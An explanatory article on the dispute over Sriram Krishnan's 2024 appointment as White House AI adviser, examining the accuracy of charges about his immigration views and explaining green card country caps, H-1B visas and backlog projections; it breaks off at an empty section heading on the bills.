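# The skilled-immigration controversy over Sriram Krishnan's December 2024 White House appointment

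## Who is Sriram Krishnan, and what was he appointed to do?

On 22 December 2024 President-elect Donald Trump named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born investor and former technology executive, as senior White House policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI). The appointment set off an argument about immigration. A month earlier Krishnan had written on X in favour of removing the country caps on green cards, which normally limit people born in any one country to 7% of each year's grants of permanent residence. Some of Trump's MAGA supporters concluded that the new administration would put foreign workers ahead of American ones. Others objected to Krishnan because he was Indian. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* attributed the anger to both causes. Within days the argument had spread to the H-1B, a temporary work visa that goes mostly to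 Indians, and to the influence of Elon Musk and other technology figures over Trump.

### From Chennai to Andreessen Horowitz

Krishnan comes from a middle-class Tamil family in Chennai, in southern India, where his father worked in insurance, according to ThePrint's *How SRM graduate Sriram Krishnan ended up at the White House* (2026). He was born in 1984 and earned a degree in information technology in 2005. While a student, he met Aarthi Ramamurthy, now his wife, in a Yahoo chat room where a mutual friend had put them to work on a coding project. S. Somasegar, a Microsoft executive, later recruited them both.

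Krishnan moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft. He came on an L-1 visa, which lets a company transfer an employee from a foreign office to an American one. He stayed in Seattle for a little over six years, working mostly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. He became an American citizen in 2016, eight years before Trump picked him.

After Microsoft, Krishnan held a series of product jobs, in which he decided what software should do and led the teams that built it. Robison (2022) lists them in *Twitter's next CEO could be this 6-foot-6 VC who loves pro wrestling*. At Facebook, from 2013, he worked on Audience Network, which places advertisers' ads in other companies' mobile games and apps. At Snap, from 2016, he helped build the advertising system shortly before the company went public. At Twitter, from 2017 to 2019, he ran the teams responsible for the timeline,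 direct messages and search.

He then became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. Axios dates this to late 2020, but Andreessen (2021) announced it on 3 February 2021 in the firm's welcome note, *Sriram Krishnan*. The note mentioned that Krishnan had already been consulting for the firm for nine months, which may explain the difference. In 2023 Krishnan moved to London to open the firm's first office abroad, where he focused on cryptocurrency start-ups.

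His connection with Musk dates from the same period. In early 2021, Musk was a guest on a talk show that Krishnan and Ramamurthy hosted on Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations. When Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, Andreessen Horowitz invested $400 million. Krishnan, who had worked at Twitter, joined the small circle helping Musk run it, which also included the investor David Sacks. Krishnan described the work as temporary and said he was still "very much in my day job". There was nevertheless speculation that Musk might make him chief executive, but Musk eventually chose someone else.

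Bloomberg's *Krishnan to Leave Andreessen, Talks With Musk on Future Role* (2024) reported in late November 2024 that Krishnan was leaving the firm and had talked to Musk about joining Musk's project to cut government spending. According to Axios, he left before Trump had offered a job to either him or Sacks. These reports gave some support to the view that Krishnan was Musk's man in the White House. His career gave much less reason to think he was interested in running immigration policy. He had never held a government post, and his experience of the immigration system came from going through it himself.

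### The post

Trump announced Krishnan's appointment on his social network, Truth Social, along with three other technology appointments. Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024) covers the other three. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, was to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had been Kratsios's deputy, was to run the president's council of science advisers from day to day. Bo Hines, a former congressional candidate, got the equivalent job on a new council for cryptocurrency.

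Mediaite's *Trump Taps Former College Football Player Bo Hines as Director* (2024) reprinted the whole announcement. Trump made Krishnan a senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP. He wrote that Krishnan's job was to keep the United States ahead in AI and to "help shape and coordinate A.I. policy" throughout the government, alongside Sacks and the president's council of science advisers. Much of the later argument assumed a bigger job than this. Trump gave one biographical detail, that Krishnan had been a founding member of Microsoft's Azure team, and did not mention immigration.

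OSTP had no authority over immigration either. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a briefing for Congress, describes an advisory office that Congress created in 1976 as a source of "scientific and technological analysis and judgment" for the president. The Department of Homeland Security decides on employers' petitions for foreign workers, the State Department issues visas through its consulates, and the Labor Department handles the wage rules. The country caps are set by statute, so neither Krishnan nor Trump could have abolished them without an act of Congress.

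Sacks had the more senior role. On 5 December, Trump had named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar", to guide policy on both technologies and lead the science council (Trump, 2024, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*). "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates a subject across departments, and this position was new. Sacks had been chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early years, had founded the software company Yammer and sold it to Microsoft for $1.2 billion, and ran an investment firm, Craft Ventures. Krishnan would therefore work in the office Kratsios directed, on an agenda Sacks set.

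Critics could still have replied that an adviser can influence policy without formal authority, because he talks to the people who decide. AI policy and immigration also overlap, since American AI companies employ many foreign engineers and immigrants founded a good number of those companies. Axios stressed that the job was about AI but acknowledged this overlap. It was fair to ask what Krishnan might recommend if immigration came up, but much of the outrage treated him as though he were about to take charge of the visa system. He stayed in the job until the end of June 2026.

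### Musk, Ramaswamy, Loomer and Bannon

Besides Krishnan and Sacks, four people did most to turn the appointment into a national story. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owned X, where nearly all of the quarrel took place. Trump had chosen him and Vivek Ramaswamy to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. It was not yet a government department, and This Is Tucson described it as a nongovernmental task force for finding ways to fire federal workers, cut programmes and slash regulations. Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur and the American-born son of Indian immigrants, had run against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination before endorsing him.

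On the other side, Laura Loomer was a far-right activist with a large following on X and some personal access to Trump, but no position in his campaign or the incoming administration. Her post calling Krishnan's appointment "deeply disturbing" first drew wide attention to it. Steve Bannon ran Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months and served as White House chief strategist until August 2017. By December 2024 he held no office and spoke to Trump's movement through his podcast, *War Room*.

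### Green cards, H-1B visas and the L-1

Much of the confusion in the dispute came from treating a green card and an H-1B visa as more or less the same thing. A green card holder is a permanent resident, who can work for any employer or none and can normally apply for citizenship after five years. Roughly 140,000 green cards a year go to people who qualify through work. Most of them need an employer to sponsor them, but once they have the card, they can leave that employer without losing the right to stay. Krishnan focused on how this system divides green cards among countries. Removing the country caps would change the order in which people get green cards without increasing the number available.

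An H-1B visa is temporary and tied to a job. The employer files the petition, for a position that needs at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and must pay the local going wage for that work or what it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher. The first approval usually lasts three years, and the normal maximum is six. A worker who loses the job has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different status or leave the country. A worker can change jobs only if the new employer files its own petition. This gives employers power over H-1B workers that they do not have over citizens or green card holders, and people who disagree about most other aspects of the visa have complained about it.

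Congress has limited new H-1B visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit, and renewals do not count towards it, so the number of approvals in any year is well above 85,000. For everyone else there is a lottery. Employers register the people they want in March, the government draws from the registrations, and the winners can start work in October. In the lottery for fiscal year 2024 there were about 759,000 eligible registrations, many of them duplicates in which several companies had entered the same person. At the time of Krishnan's appointment the draw took no account of pay, so a junior programmer had the same chance as a leading specialist. (Since February 2026 better-paid jobs have had more entries.)

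H-1B workers may apply for green cards, and those far enough along in the process can extend their visas past six years while they wait. For Indians the wait can be very long, because so many of them are competing for a capped share of the places. According to New Lines Magazine's *Musk and MAGA Fight Over Visas*, people born in India have received over 70% of approved H-1B visas every year since 2015, while people born in China, the next largest group, have received 12% or 13% in recent years. So a proposal about green card queues was, in practice, largely a proposal about Indians already in the country on H-1B visas, which helps explain how an argument about green cards became an argument about the H-1B.

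Krishnan came to the United States on an L-1 visa, which has no annual limit and no lottery. The employee must already have worked for the company abroad for at least a year, and cannot use the visa to work for a different employer. Managers can stay for up to seven years and specialists for up to five. Since citizenship normally requires five years of permanent residence, Krishnan probably had a green card by about 2011, which would have left him free to move to Facebook two years later.

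### What Trump's supporters expected of him

Two groups in the coalition that elected Trump in 2024 had reason to think he agreed with them about immigration. The first, the restrictionists, wanted less immigration, both legal and illegal. Many of them had supported Trump since 2016 and expected him to restrict visas for foreign workers again, as he had in his first term. They argued that Congress had meant the H-1B visa for exceptional people, but that technology companies were using it to fill ordinary jobs for less than Americans would accept. Bannon called the system a "scam". According to New India Abroad, Loomer similarly objected that removing the country caps would put foreign workers before American talent.

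The second group was the technology executives and investors who had backed Trump in 2024, including Musk, Sacks and Krishnan. They did not object to strict border enforcement, but they expected the administration to help their industry, which for them included letting it hire engineers from anywhere in the world. Musk spoke of a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent" and warned that people America turned away would work for its competitors.

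Trump had kept both restrictionists and technology investors happy by campaigning mainly against illegal immigration, on which they agreed. The Republican platform promised to favour "merit-based immigration" over admission through relatives. Restrictionists could read that as a promise of fewer immigrants, while technology investors could read it as a promise of more engineers, because the phrase does not specify how many people would be admitted. Nor does it define merit, or indicate whether an ordinary software developer on an H-1B would qualify.

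There was also some resentment of Musk. In the week before the appointment, House Republicans had dropped a bipartisan spending deal after he and Trump attacked it online, and people had begun to ask which of them was in charge. Trump addressed the question in a speech in Phoenix on the day he named Krishnan, saying of Musk, "He's not gonna be president" (This Is Tucson). The restrictionists had waited four years for Trump to return to office, and now they saw a friend of Musk's, with a published opinion on green cards, joining the White House staff. Strain (2025), an economist who favours skilled immigration, dated the rift in the coalition to that choice. The disagreement was older, but until then neither group had needed to know which side Trump agreed with.

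## What had Krishnan said about immigration, and were the charges against him accurate?

Krishnan's reputation as a campaigner on immigration came almost entirely from one sentence. On 14 November 2024 he wrote on X that it would make a big difference to "remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration". American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor* reproduced the post with its date. In American Compass' *In which Vivek and Elon say the quiet part really loud*, the conservative economist Oren Cass wrote that Krishnan was replying to Musk's request for people to send DOGE examples of "wasteful" and "insanely dumb" spending. Country caps are not an item of spending, so the suggestion did not quite fit the request. Krishnan did not say how Congress should change the law or how many people it should admit.

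In the post, Krishnan supported two different changes, separated by a slash. The first, removing the country caps, would leave the number of green cards as it was. The second, "unlock skilled immigration," is vaguer, but it is hard to read as anything except a wish for more skilled immigrants. His critics and defenders argued mostly about the country caps, though their real disagreement was over the second change.

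He also wrote that "we need the best, regardless of where they happen to be born", and called it a "bizarre quirk" that the caps depend on country of birth rather than citizenship. He was right about the rule. An engineer born in Chennai who becomes a Canadian citizen will generally still wait in the Indian queue. An Indian explainer, *What’s the row over Trump’s AI adviser Sriram Krishnan’s immigration views?*, presented this remark as Krishnan's answer to his critics, but the South China Morning Post printed it as a continuation of the November post, which seems likelier. Latin Times (2024) reported at the height of the row that Krishnan had said nothing about the attacks and that his latest post was a holiday message.

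In a post in early December, he also suggested ways to encourage people to start companies in the United States. He wanted a visa category for founders, and he wanted the government to "allow H-1B visa holders to start companies or transition to entrepreneur visas", as Gujarat Samachar's *Trump’s AI advisor advocate of removing H1B visa country cap?* (2024) quoted him. (An H-1B worker can own part of a start-up, but normally cannot work for it unless it sponsors him.) No copy of the original post has turned up, so its wording depends on newspaper quotations, but the Indian outlets that mention it agree on what it proposed.

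None of the coverage quoted anything Krishnan had said about immigration before 14 November. Business Today's *Trump appoints Indian-American as AI advisor* (2024) called him a "long-time advocate" of immigration reform, but gave no example.

### Loomer's first attack

Loomer criticized the appointment on 23 December, the day after Trump announced it, according to Libertarian Guide's *Can Nativists and Dynamists Coexist Within Trump’s MAGA Coalition?*. She called it "deeply disturbing" and said it was alarming how many "career leftists" were getting jobs under Trump while holding views opposed to his America First agenda. She attached Krishnan's November post, which was less than six weeks old, although Gandhi (2024) described it as an old tweet in *Sriram Krishnan faces racism post-Trump role, Elon Musk offers support*.

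Her main complaint was about jobs. She asked how the country could control immigration when Trump had appointed "this guy who wants to REMOVE all restrictions on green card caps". She wrote that foreign students would come and "take jobs that should be given to American STEM students". American Kahani's *Vivek Ramaswamy Faces Online Backlash for Supporting Immigrant Workers on H-1B Visas* seems closest to her original text, since it keeps the capitals and a typing error that other outlets removed.

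Loomer also wrote that foreign students made up 78% of Silicon Valley's employees. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives a similar figure, about 70%, for the share of college-educated technology workers there who were born abroad. But that group includes people who arrived as children and people who, like Krishnan, have been citizens for years, and very few of its members are foreign students.

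### Did he want to abolish all limits on green cards?

None of Krishnan's known posts proposed removing the overall annual limit on green cards. He named only the country caps. Sacks publicly corrected the claim, writing, "Sriram didn't say he wants to remove all caps on green cards," and adding that Krishnan had meant "*country* caps". He explained that Indian applicants had an 11-year wait while people from many other countries had none. Sacks was slightly imprecise in saying that every country gets the same number of green cards, because the 7% country cap is a maximum that most countries never reach.

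The charge kept spreading after the correction. The South China Morning Post quoted an X user who said that Krishnan wanted to give Indians "unlimited access to the US". Without country caps, Indians would still have had to compete for places within the overall limit.

After Loomer had made Krishnan's proposal sound much bigger than it was, his friends made it sound smaller. Sacks said that Krishnan wanted the system to be "entirely merit-based" and did not want an unlimited programme. Sacks knew him well, and both claims may well be true, but neither appears in the posts that the press quoted. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, agreed with Sacks and added that "DOGE for immigration doesn't mean more immigration", which is difficult to reconcile with Krishnan's call to unlock skilled immigration.

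### Had he campaigned for more H-1B visas?

Press reports conflicted on whether Krishnan had taken a public position on H-1B visas. Axios reported that he "hasn't specifically commented on H-1B visas" and that claims to the contrary on social media were wrong. But American Kahani and India Weekly both said he had been "vocal about expanding" the H-1B programme. Similar claims appeared outside the Indian and Indian-American press. McKenzie (2024), in *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*, a news brief from the American Institute of Physics, said he had supported "greatly expanding access" to the visas, and The Independent wrote of his "support of H-1B visas for Indian immigrants".

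None of these outlets quoted Krishnan asking for more H-1B visas. Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, pointed out that the November post did not mention the H-1B. A volunteer fact-checker had made a similar point on 24 December in a draft Community Note, a correction that X users write and other users rate before X decides whether to show it. The volunteer wrote that there was "no verified statement from Krishnan" in favour of removing H-1B limits (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). An anonymous draft note is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with everything else that can be checked.

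Axios was not quite right either, if the Indian outlets quoted the December post accurately. In that post Krishnan did comment on the H-1B, saying that people who already had the visa should be free to start companies. That change would not raise the annual limit on new H-1B visas. A new visa for founders probably would bring in more people, though through a different programme. No known statement by Krishnan supports the charge that he campaigned for more H-1B visas, but the claim that he wanted H-1B holders to be able to start companies is probably true.

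A misunderstanding of the country caps may explain how the stronger claim arose. Business Today reported that no more than 7% of H-1B visas could go to people from one country. The H-1B has no such cap, which is why Indians could receive most of the visas year after year. Gujarat Samachar made the same mistake in its headline, and even Libertarian Guide, which took Krishnan's side, said Loomer had complained about caps on H-1B visas when she had written about green cards. Anyone who thinks the country cap applies to the H-1B will naturally read Krishnan's November post as a request for more H-1B visas for Indians.

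Krishnan might still have welcomed a larger H-1B programme. The term "skilled immigration" is broad enough to include one, and critics could reasonably guess that he would support it. But several newspapers reported this guess as something he had said.

### Was he a foreign national?

On the day of the announcement, an X user calling himself Rufus objected that Krishnan was "an Indian foreign national who wants to increase legal immigration", in a post included in American Kahani's report. The claim about his nationality was false. Krishnan had been an American citizen since 2016, and India does not allow dual citizenship, so he was no longer legally an Indian national. The Daily Beast nevertheless called him "the Indian national" in *Laura Loomer Apologizes After She ‘Doxxes’ Trump’s AI Guy*.

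Sacks replied on 25 December that Krishnan had "been a U.S. citizen for a decade", in a post that New India Abroad reproduced. It had been about eight years, but Krishnan was a citizen either way. On 26 December, another draft Community Note in Birdwatch Archive pointed out that he was a citizen.

### Was he a "career leftist" who backed Kamala Harris?

As evidence, Loomer posted Federal Election Commission donor records that she said showed Krishnan giving to Harris's presidential campaign. The List's *Laura Loomer Stirs Up Trump Drama With Embarrassingly False Claim* reports that she wrote, "You didn't even vote for Trump," and accused him of wanting to "infiltrate" the administration.

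Loomer had confused Krishnan with a donor of the same name. Sacks told her that the donor was "a different person with the same name", a venture capitalist at another firm, and asked sarcastically whether she had told the president yet. A Community Note in Birdwatch Archive also identified the donor as another Sriram Krishnan and linked to his X account. The mistake is easy to make because searching the commission's database by name returns every donor who shares it. According to another note in Birdwatch Archive, Loomer had ignored namesakes among 18 other matches. The records normally also list a donor's employer and occupation, which were the obvious details to check. The other Krishnan joked that he should turn up at the White House on inauguration day "to claim a desk", according to Jayaraman in *President-elect Trump’s Tech Appointment Ignites Debate on Immigration, Culture, and Innovation*.

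Loomer deleted her post and apologised for "accidentally doxxing" Krishnan, meaning that she had exposed his personal details by sharing the records. She called this "an honest mistake". In the passages that The Daily Beast quoted, she did not admit that the Harris donation was another man's.

Loomer was more accurate about Krishnan's link to Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district covers part of Silicon Valley. Latin Times reported that Krishnan was a donor to Khanna, and Khanna did not dispute it. According to Jayaraman, he replied to Loomer, "Yes, I am proud of his support," and added that he was for reforming the H-1B system. He also said the test of Loomer's influence with Trump would be whether Krishnan kept the job, and predicted that Krishnan would: "My money is on him." This probably didn't help Krishnan much. Loomer took it as proof that Democrats and technology investors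 were mocking Trump's loyal supporters, and asked whether those supporters should stay at home in the 2026 elections.

Supporting one Democrat does not make someone a career leftist, especially in Silicon Valley, where many investors have given to the local congressman. Little else in Krishnan's past supported the label. He had helped Musk take over Twitter, and he worked for a firm whose two founders each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump campaign group, as the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) records. An employer's donations are poor evidence of an employee's politics, though, and nobody has produced evidence of how Krishnan voted. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, included him in a series about "villains", which suggests that the left did not regard him as one of its own.

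### Would he shape immigration policy?

Sacks wrote on 25 December that Krishnan would "have no influence over U.S. immigration policy" and, according to Kraus, made the same promise about the whole AI team. He also said he would "completely trust Stephen Miller" to handle immigration in the White House. Miller was the adviser behind many of the immigration restrictions of Trump's first term, so this was about the strongest reassurance Sacks could offer restrictionists. He also told Loomer that the border should be sealed before any discussion of legal immigration.

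Some of Krishnan's critics had been more careful than Loomer. One X user hoped the influence of people like him would stay within technology and not "spill into immigration policy", a worry about the future that could not have been false when it was written. Friendly newspapers went further. Business Today expected Krishnan to play a "crucial role" in immigration reform, and Gujarat Samachar reported that people hoping for visas were delighted. Both friendly newspapers and hostile activists therefore spread the idea that Trump had put an ally of Indian visa applicants in charge of something.

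The public record of Krishnan's time in office supports Sacks. According to the Revolving Door Project, Krishnan worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, a framework for AI legislation and an executive order against state AI laws. Its profile of him lists no immigration work, though the group is progressive and might not have looked for any, and private conversations leave no public record. But there was little sign of immigration work elsewhere in his office either. Kraus describes a July 2025 event where someone asked Kratsios, the head of OSTP, how the administration meant to recruit the world's best AI researchers. Kratsios talked mostly about electricians and other tradespeople, and proposed no changes to visas.

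### Did his views contradict "America First"?

Loomer wrote, "This is not America First policy" (Jayaraman and Fortune, 2024). Unlike her claim about Harris, this charge cannot be checked against the record, because Trump's supporters disagreed about what the slogan meant for legal immigration. Loomer took it to mean keeping jobs for Americans, and asked in another post how it could be America First "to let Indians replace America's top talent", according to The Daily Dot's *Did Elon Musk burn Laura Loomer’s blue check*. The investor Joe Lonsdale declared that "My friend Sriram is America First" because he took the slogan to mean making the country richer and stronger than its rivals, though even he said he was against more "low-end" H-1B workers.

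Trump's own words gave Krishnan's side some support. In June 2024 he told the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that foreigners who graduate from an American college should "automatically" get a green card with their diploma, a promise UnHerd recalled during the row. Taken literally, this went further than removing the country caps, since it would have required many more green cards. Krishnan was not far from ordinary Trump voters either. Kraus cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 71% of Trump supporters favoured admitting more high-skilled immigrants legally. That supports Sacks's remark that backing for a limited number of such immigrants was still "a prevalent view on the right", though people who favour high-skilled immigration may not have ordinary programmers in mind.

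Restrictionists had a real disagreement with Krishnan even without the false charges. Rufus was wrong about Krishnan's citizenship but right that he wanted to increase legal immigration. Someone who thinks the country already admits too many foreign workers has good reason to oppose that, whatever distinction Sacks draws between kinds of cap. Cass made the best case against Krishnan's position. He accepted that almost nobody objects to admitting truly exceptional people, but he criticized Krishnan's priorities because Krishnan, when asked how to make government more efficient, had thought first of bringing in skilled foreigners. Cass called this "a peculiar place to start" and asked why the technology industry was not trying harder to create jobs for which it could hire Americans. The posts by Krishnan that the press quoted did not mention American workers.

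## What would removing the country caps on green cards do?

Removing the country caps would shorten the wait for people born in India and, in most categories, for people born in China, and would lengthen it for almost everyone else. Krishnan's defenders stressed that the total number of green cards would not rise, but Congress has argued mostly about who would have to wait longer.

### How the law shares out the places

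In 1990, Congress set the present limit of 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. Workers' spouses and children count towards the limit and receive more than half of the green cards. According to a 2025 essay for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, only about 60,000 a year go to people for their own skills and jobs.

The law divides the 140,000 employment-based green cards among five preference categories. The three largest, EB-1, EB-2 and EB-3, get 40,040 places each a year. EB-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability", outstanding professors and researchers, and some managers of multinational companies. EB-2 is for professionals with advanced degrees and people of exceptional ability. EB-3 covers jobs that need a bachelor's degree or at least two years' training, plus a limited number of less skilled jobs. The other 20,000 or so places go to investors and to a mixed group that includes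 religious workers.

The 7% country cap in the U.S. Code's *Numerical limitations on individual foreign states* applies on top of these limits. It allows each country 9,800 employment-based green cards a year, including about 2,800 in each of the three main categories, regardless of the country's population. An applicant can use a spouse's country of birth if the couple would otherwise be separated, so an engineer born in India whose wife was born in France can join the shorter French line.

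The same section of the law forbids discrimination over "place of birth" in issuing immigrant visas, but makes an exception for the caps. The caps, which Indians now call discriminatory, began as part of a reform against discrimination. Until 1965 the United States gave each country its own quota, and the quotas heavily favoured northern and western Europe. Congress replaced them with one ceiling for every country, at first 20,000 people a year, and changed it to 7% in 1990.

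A worker's place in line depends on their priority date. For most EB-2 and EB-3 applicants, this is the day the employer asks the Labor Department to certify that no suitable American is available for the job. For those who do not need this certification, it is the day their petition reaches the immigration service. Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates in its Visa Bulletin, with separate dates for countries where demand is too high. Only people with a priority date earlier than the cut-off can get green cards. If too many apply, the department can move the cut-off to an earlier date.

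Applicants from capped countries can also receive places that nobody else uses. Unused EB-1 places pass to EB-2, and unused EB-2 places pass to EB-3. Unused family-sponsored green cards go to the employment categories the following year. Since 2000, if a category has more places in a quarter than eligible applicants, the cap does not apply to the remaining places. As a result, Indians received 28,570 employment-based green cards in fiscal year 2023, or 14.5% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Employment-Based Immigration Policy* (2024). But EB-2, where most Indians are waiting, usually has few places left over. In fiscal year 2019, Indians received 9,008 green cards in EB-1 and only 2,908 in EB-2.

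### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 green cards a year and no country may have more than seven. Country A has 300 people waiting and sends seven new applicants a year. The other countries together send 93, and none of them reaches the cap. Country A's queue never gets shorter, because seven people join it each year and seven leave. Someone who joins today will wait about 43 years (300 divided by 7), while applicants from other countries do not wait.

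Without the cap, everyone joins one queue. The 300 people from Country A applied first, so they take every green card for three years. In that time, 279 people from other countries and 21 from Country A line up behind them. From then on, everyone waits about three years. The government still issues 100 green cards a year and the queue still has 300 people in it, but most of them now come from other countries.

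In the example, the number of new applicants equals the number of green cards, so the common wait stays at three years. In the actual system, about 262,000 workers and family members joined the queues for the three main categories in fiscal 2018, when 120,120 green cards were available in those categories, so a common queue would keep getting longer. Indians also made up roughly 60% of the people joining the EB-2 queue, so they would still receive a large share of the green cards after the old backlog had cleared.

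### The queue in December 2024 and now

The National Foundation for American Policy's *Employment-Based Immigration Backlogs and Waiting Times* (2026) estimates that about 1.26 million people were waiting in the three main employment-based categories in December 2025. Almost a million of them, or 79%, were Indian, including about 732,000 in EB-2. About 128,000 were from China, 40,000 from the Philippines and roughly 100,000 from all other countries.

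These figures are less exact than they look. The government counts approved petitions for workers. The foundation, which considers the annual limit too low, estimated the number of family members itself. Some workers have more than one petition and may be counted twice, and the Congressional Research Service dropped its estimate of the queue for that reason. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 1.2 million, which may well have the same problem.

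The cut-off dates are more reliable. For December 2024, Ogletree Deakins' *December 2024 Visa Bulletin Shows Final Action Date Advances for India* gives the Indian dates that had moved, and EIG Law's *December 2024 Visa Bulletin Released* confirms that the others had not changed since November. The later dates come from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates*, which copies them from the State Department's document.

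| Category and bulletin | India | China | Most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, December 2024 | 1 Feb 2022 | 8 Nov 2022 | No wait |
| EB-1, November 2026 | 1 Feb 2023 | 1 Aug 2023 | No wait |
| EB-2, December 2024 | 1 Aug 2012 | 22 Mar 2020 | 15 Mar 2023 |
| EB-2, November 2026 | 1 Nov 2013 | 1 Oct 2021 | 1 Apr 2025 |
| EB-3, December 2024 | 8 Nov 2012 | 1 Apr 2020 | 15 Nov 2022 |
| EB-3, November 2026 | 22 Jan 2014 | 22 Jan 2022 | 15 Jun 2024 |

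India's dates did not change in the latest bulletin, for December 2026, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). In two years the Indian EB-2 and EB-3 lines moved forward only about 15 months, so people reaching the front had waited longer than those who reached it in 2024. The EB-2 line did not move for part of that time. Business Today's *US July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported that India had used up its EB-2 places for the year and no more would be available until October.

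### Do Indians wait 11 years?

The 11-year wait Sacks cited in Krishnan's defence was slightly too low for Indians then reaching the front of the line. The December 2024 cut-offs imply a wait of 12 years and four months in EB-2 and just over 12 years in EB-3, but less than three years in EB-1.

The 11-year figure greatly understated the wait for Indians joining the line in the two larger categories, EB-2 and EB-3. The people who got green cards in 2024 had applied in 2012, and the queue behind them had grown much longer since. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that in fiscal 2016 the government approved EB-2 petitions covering nearly 99,000 Indians, including family members. That year, 4,407 Indians received EB-2 green cards. The foundation estimates that an Indian who applies in 2026 will wait 179 years in EB-2, 38 years in EB-3 and four to five years in EB-1.

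The foundation gets figures such as 179 years by comparing the number of people waiting with the number of green cards they can expect each year. Nobody will actually wait that long, and some of those people will die, leave the country or qualify in another way. An Indian who joins the EB-2 queue today will probably never get a green card through it unless the law changes.

Sacks was also only partly right that applicants from many other countries had no wait. Most countries had no queue in EB-1, but their EB-2 and EB-3 cut-off dates were about two years old. Some of that wait overlaps with required paperwork, since the Labor Department's certificate alone can take more than a year. He was right that Indians wait much longer than others, and could have made the point more strongly.

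### Who would gain and who would lose

The most detailed projection is in *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog*, which the Congressional Research Service published in March 2020. The report compares existing law with S. 386, a Senate bill that would have phased out the caps over three years. The table gives the expected wait, in years, for someone whose petition is approved at the start of fiscal 2030.

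| Category | India, caps kept | China, caps kept | Most other countries, caps kept | Everyone, caps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| EB-2 | 436 | 51 | 1 | 37 |
| EB-3 | 48 | 17 | 5 | 11 |

Indians would gain most from removing the caps. But the wait for a French or Nigerian engineer in the EB-2 category would rise from about a year to 37 years, so long that many people would in effect never get a green card. The total backlog would grow from about 915,000 to 2.2 million with or without the caps.

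The projection has not predicted the backlog's size well. At that rate the queue would have passed 1.5 million by the end of 2025, well above the National Foundation for American Policy's estimate of 1.26 million. One reason is that the pandemic left many family-sponsored green cards unused, which added more than 280,000 green cards to the employment categories between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The administration's restrictions on family immigration since 2025 could have a similar effect. The exact waits in the table are therefore doubtful, but the general pattern is much more reliable because it follows from having more applicants than available green cards.

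In fiscal 2023, 75% of those who received employment-based green cards were already in the United States, so removing the caps would at first mainly give permanent residence to Indians who already had American jobs. This differs considerably from Loomer's description of foreign students arriving to take jobs from Americans, although the change could attract more Indians later.

### The arguments over the caps

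Supporters of removing the caps argue that they treat applicants unequally. Two engineers may do the same job for the same company and apply on the same day, but one may wait decades longer because she was born in India. Defenders of the caps answer that without them, applicants from a few countries would take nearly all the green cards. The State Department likewise says the ceiling is meant to prevent "monopolization" by applicants from a few countries.

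This fear of concentration is realistic, at least for a long transition. In the second and third years under S. 386, India could have received up to about 30,600 of the 40,040 places in EB-2, more than ten times what it got in 2019. Supporters reply that country of birth would no longer matter once the old backlog had cleared. That is true of the rules, but Indians would still receive a large share because they make up so many of the applicants. People who think fairness is owed to individuals will find little wrong with this, while those who want immigrants from a wide range of countries will object.

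The caps also make it harder for workers to change jobs, because they prolong the dependence on an employer that comes with an H-1B visa. The Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves workers open to exploitation, because they risk losing their place in the queue if they leave. The risk is smaller once the government has approved the first petition, since the worker can then usually keep the old priority date. But the new employer still has to file a new petition and normally needs a new certificate from the Labor Department. Children can also lose the right to stay in the country if they turn 21 before their parents get green cards.

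Removing the caps would free many Indians from this dependence sooner. But it would make applicants from other countries depend on their employers for much longer than they do now, because EB-2 would have a common queue of 37 years. Supporters rarely dwell on this, and it seems to me a serious weakness in the mobility argument.

Each side says the other's policy encourages companies to recruit in India. Critics of the caps cited by the Congressional Research Service, including the law professor Maria Ontiveros, say employers have a reason to prefer Indian and Chinese workers because the long wait makes it hard for them to leave. Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, has argued that scrapping the caps would help companies that avoid hiring American technology workers. A quicker green card would also make an American job more attractive to Indians,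 so more of them might apply, and their waits could grow again. Both effects are plausible, but the 2020 projection cannot show which is larger because it assumes that the number of new petitions stays the same whatever Congress does.

Other industries have reasons to defend the caps. Indian applicants work mostly in computing, while Filipino applicants are mostly nurses, who have no dedicated temporary visa and usually come through EB-3. In the 2020 projection, removing the caps raised the wait for Filipinos in EB-3 from two years to 11 by fiscal 2030. The sponsors of S. 386 responded by reserving up to 4,400 places a year for nurses and physical therapists, plus places for their families, but only for six years.

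The immigration lawyer Ira Kurzban opposed removing the caps for a different reason. He argued that the basic problem is too few green cards, and that removal would only shift the wait from some people to others. Supporters such as David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, could answer that removing the caps leaves the annual total unchanged, so a bill to do it would pass more easily in a Congress where many members oppose any increase.

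### What happened to the bills

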